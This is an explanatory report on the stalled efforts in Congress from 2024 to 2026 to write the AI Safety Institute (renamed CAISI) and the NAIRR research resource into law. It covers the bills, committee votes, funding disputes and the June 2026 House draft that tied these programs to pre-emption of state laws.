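Neither bill has become law. Committees in both chambers approved the bills or their companions in 2024, but that Congress ended without a floor vote on any of them. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved new bills for the two programs, the AI Safety Institute and the NAIRR, but there is no sign that the Senate has acted on its own versions. Both programs have continued without a statute, the institute under a new name and the NAIRR as a pilot.

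| Bill | Program | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Safety Institute | Senate committee approval, July 31, 2024 |
| H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | AI Safety Institute | House committee approval, September 11, 2024 |
| S. 2714, CREATE AI Act | NAIRR | Senate committee approval, July 31, 2024 |
| H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | NAIRR | House committee approval, September 11, 2024 |
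| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | Introduction, February 26, 2026 |
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | House committee approval, June 25, 2026 |
| S. 4441, CREATE AI Act | NAIRR | Introduction, April 29, 2026 |
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | NAIRR | House committee approval, June 25, 2026 |

### The first attempt

The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on July 31, 2024, along with several others on AI. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, endorsed seven of the bills and asked the full Senate to take them up as soon as possible. By then the Future of AI Innovation Act had three more leading sponsors: Democrat Ben Ray Luján, Republican Roger Wicker and independent Kyrsten Sinema. The bill was amended, but the main parts of the April text survived. The committee's summary of the approved version still lists the institute, the testbeds,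 the prize competitions, the public datasets and the international alliance.

The House Science Committee approved the companion CREATE AI Act that September, along with H.R. 9497, the narrower House bill on the institute. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, later said the CREATE AI Act "was ready for the finish line last congress" (*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, 2026). But neither chamber's leaders brought it to the floor.

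Axios reported that supporters of the Future of AI Innovation Act hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass. They tried the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. This was a sensible choice, since most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has gone through that bill (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

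The attempt failed because a few Senate Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. Negotiators on the defense bill usually want both parties' leaders on the responsible committee to accept an outside measure, so Cruz's opposition mattered more than a single vote.

Axios does not report Cruz's reasons. Some conservatives saw the institute as an unauthorized regulator, as National Review's attack on it that year shows. Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025, with its waivers from federal rules, suggests a similar distrust of federal oversight, but it is weak evidence of what he objected to a year earlier.

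The sponsors had tried to answer this kind of objection when the committee voted in July. Cantwell and Young stressed that the standards would be voluntary. Hickenlooper said the institute could do its work "without compromising our position at the forefront of this technology." Blackburn highlighted the bill's search for regulatory barriers to AI innovation, which critics of regulation might like.

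Blackburn, Young and Wicker are all Republicans, and Wicker was his party's senior member on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense bill. Even with his support, the sponsors could not get the measure into that bill.

Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Committee approvals do not carry over, so the sponsors needed new bills and new votes. Republicans had won control of the Senate, and Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee.

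### The programs without a law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Axios described the change as part of the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth of the technology. Lutnick did not need Congress's approval to make it. If the 2024 bill had passed, the institute's name and duties would have been set by law, and he could have changed its priorities but not its legal mission.

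Despite its new name, the center's work seems to have changed little. Axios describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact on testing and collaborative research, much the same role the institute had under Biden. Trump went further around the beginning of June 2026, when he signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced AI systems), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

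CAISI's budget remained small. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling as in fiscal 2024. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, SIIA said that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding. SIIA was arguing for the bill and using round figures, so its comparison is best treated as rough.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in June 2026 that he was working to secure more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 spending bills. His statement appears in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

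The NAIRR pilot kept its name, and an NSF spokesman said in 2025 that it was still running even though Trump had revoked Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF had launched the pilot a year before the revocation, so it had already carried out the instruction to create it.

The pilot also fit the new administration's plans more easily than the institute did. Senator Rounds argued that the NAIRR would help achieve the goals of Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Companies kept contributing, including Microsoft, which offered Azure credits that August. But the NAIRR was still a pilot in June 2026, almost two and a half years after it opened.

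### The second attempt

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that their version would fund the NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. The 2023 bill had relied mainly on annual appropriations to NSF.

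Avoiding new spending probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support. It would also make the NAIRR more like the pilot, with its size depending on how much companies such as Microsoft chose to give. Critics had already complained that donors to the pilot attached conditions to their contributions, and that complaint would apply more strongly to a permanent program built on donations.

Cantwell and Young waited until February 26, 2026 to reintroduce the Future of AI Innovation Act, now S. 3952. They had adapted it to the new administration. Senator Todd Young's office's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presented the new version as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI." The sponsors' summaries from 2024 and 2026 differ in several ways:

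- In 2024 the institute was to develop "rigorous testing for advanced AI models and systems." In 2026 the center is to develop voluntary guidelines and standards that promote long-term innovation, along with benchmarks and evaluations.
- The 2024 testbeds were for in-depth evaluation of the most complex models. The 2026 summary describes tools and testing environments in which companies would evaluate their own systems.
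- Quantum computing and robotics are now among the technologies that the testbeds would combine with AI.
- The international part now includes a research collaboration between scientific institutions, as well as cooperation on standards.

These are summaries, so they are better evidence of a change in emphasis than of a change in legal powers. The two lead sponsors' releases also differed slightly. Young's left civil society out of the list of partners, while Cantwell's kept it and still called the center the "NIST AI Safety Institute" in one heading.

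The new emphasis appealed to some on the right. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praised the bill for aligning CAISI's mission with the White House's plans. But the bill still needed approval from Cruz's committee, and there is no sign that the committee has voted on it.

Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Booker reintroduced the Senate CREATE AI Act on April 29, 2026, as S. 4441. The 2023 text listed support for the testing and evaluation of AI systems as one of the NAIRR's four goals. The summary of the new bill from Young's office lists AI tools for the US workforce instead. FedScoop reported that the bill would still support testing by providing testbeds in a project with NIST.

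FedScoop also wrote that Heinrich had led the bill out of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. This appears to refer to the committee's July 2024 vote, because the sponsors had not yet introduced a Senate version in the new Congress.

### The House proposals of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They proposed rules for developers of frontier models and a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but the override would have applied to the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois.

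The draft also incorporated a dozen existing bipartisan bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists S. 3952 and H.R. 2385 among them. The draft would have established CAISI and the NAIRR in law.

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have made CAISI a different kind of body from the institute in the 2024 bill. It gave the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the center. Many of the center's duties were similar to the institute's, such as voluntary standards and guidelines on watermarking, but it would also have compared American AI with that of foreign competitors.

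CAISI would also have helped enforce binding rules. Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) would have had to hire auditors licensed by the center and report safety incidents to it. The US attorney general, and in some cases state attorneys general, could have sought penalties of up to $1 million a day. Cantwell and Young's 2024 bill, by contrast, would have given NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

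The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times the maximum in its fiscal 2026 appropriation. But the center's authorities would have ended three years after enactment, so it would not have had the permanent mandate the 2024 bill offered.

The draft followed the donation model for the NAIRR. It would have let the program accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

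The combination split the groups that had campaigned for the institute in 2024. ITI welcomed the plan to put the NAIRR into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed S. 3952 in February, but its president, Brad Carson, now called the override of state laws a "generational mistake." Microsoft had signed both letters the two organizations arranged in 2024.

A House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft, in which Obernolte and Trahan had tied two programs with broad support to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. The commission said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

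The House Science Committee took up the programs separately on June 25. It approved H.R. 2385 29 to 0, with technical changes from Obernolte and an amendment by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make the NAIRR's resources interoperable. Obernolte warned that advanced research might otherwise happen "behind closed doors by large companies." The committee's page, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists ITI, SeedAI and the engineers' association IEEE-USA as endorsers, but not Microsoft or any other large technology company.

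By the same margin the committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. This was Obernolte's bill to authorize CAISI, with Foushee and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, as fellow sponsors. It would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. The bill has none of the draft's override of state laws and is much narrower than S. 3952. The House Science Committee accepted amendments that added three subjects to the center's work:

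- standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence
- research on explaining and interpreting how AI systems work
- trends in AI systems that conduct AI research and development autonomously

Members postponed a decision on funding. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million total, compared with $300 million over three years in the June draft. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He said members would have a better idea of the right amount when the bill was ready for the floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

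In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that the committee should not endanger the bill's progress. In 2024, some of his fellow Republicans in the Senate had helped keep authorization of the institute out of the defense bill. Babin argued for CAISI on the grounds of cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support a body that began under Biden.

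In July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers audits, transparency and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress could therefore pass H.R. 2385 and H.R. 9363 without first settling how strictly to regulate developers.

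### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The eleven presumably include H.R. 2385 and H.R. 9363. There is no sign of a floor vote since then on either of them or on the two Senate bills. Both chambers would also have to pass identical text, which would be harder for the CAISI legislation because S. 3952 contains much that the House bill does not.

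The defense bill offered another route. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. On December 3, Congress was still weighing whether to add tighter controls on AI chips, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

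It is unclear whether either version of the defense bill includes CAISI or the NAIRR. The previous year's defense bill, enacted in December 2025, contained a title on AI and other emerging technologies but gave neither program its own statute. If Congress does not enact the current bills by early January 2027, they will lapse too, and their sponsors will have to introduce them a third time.
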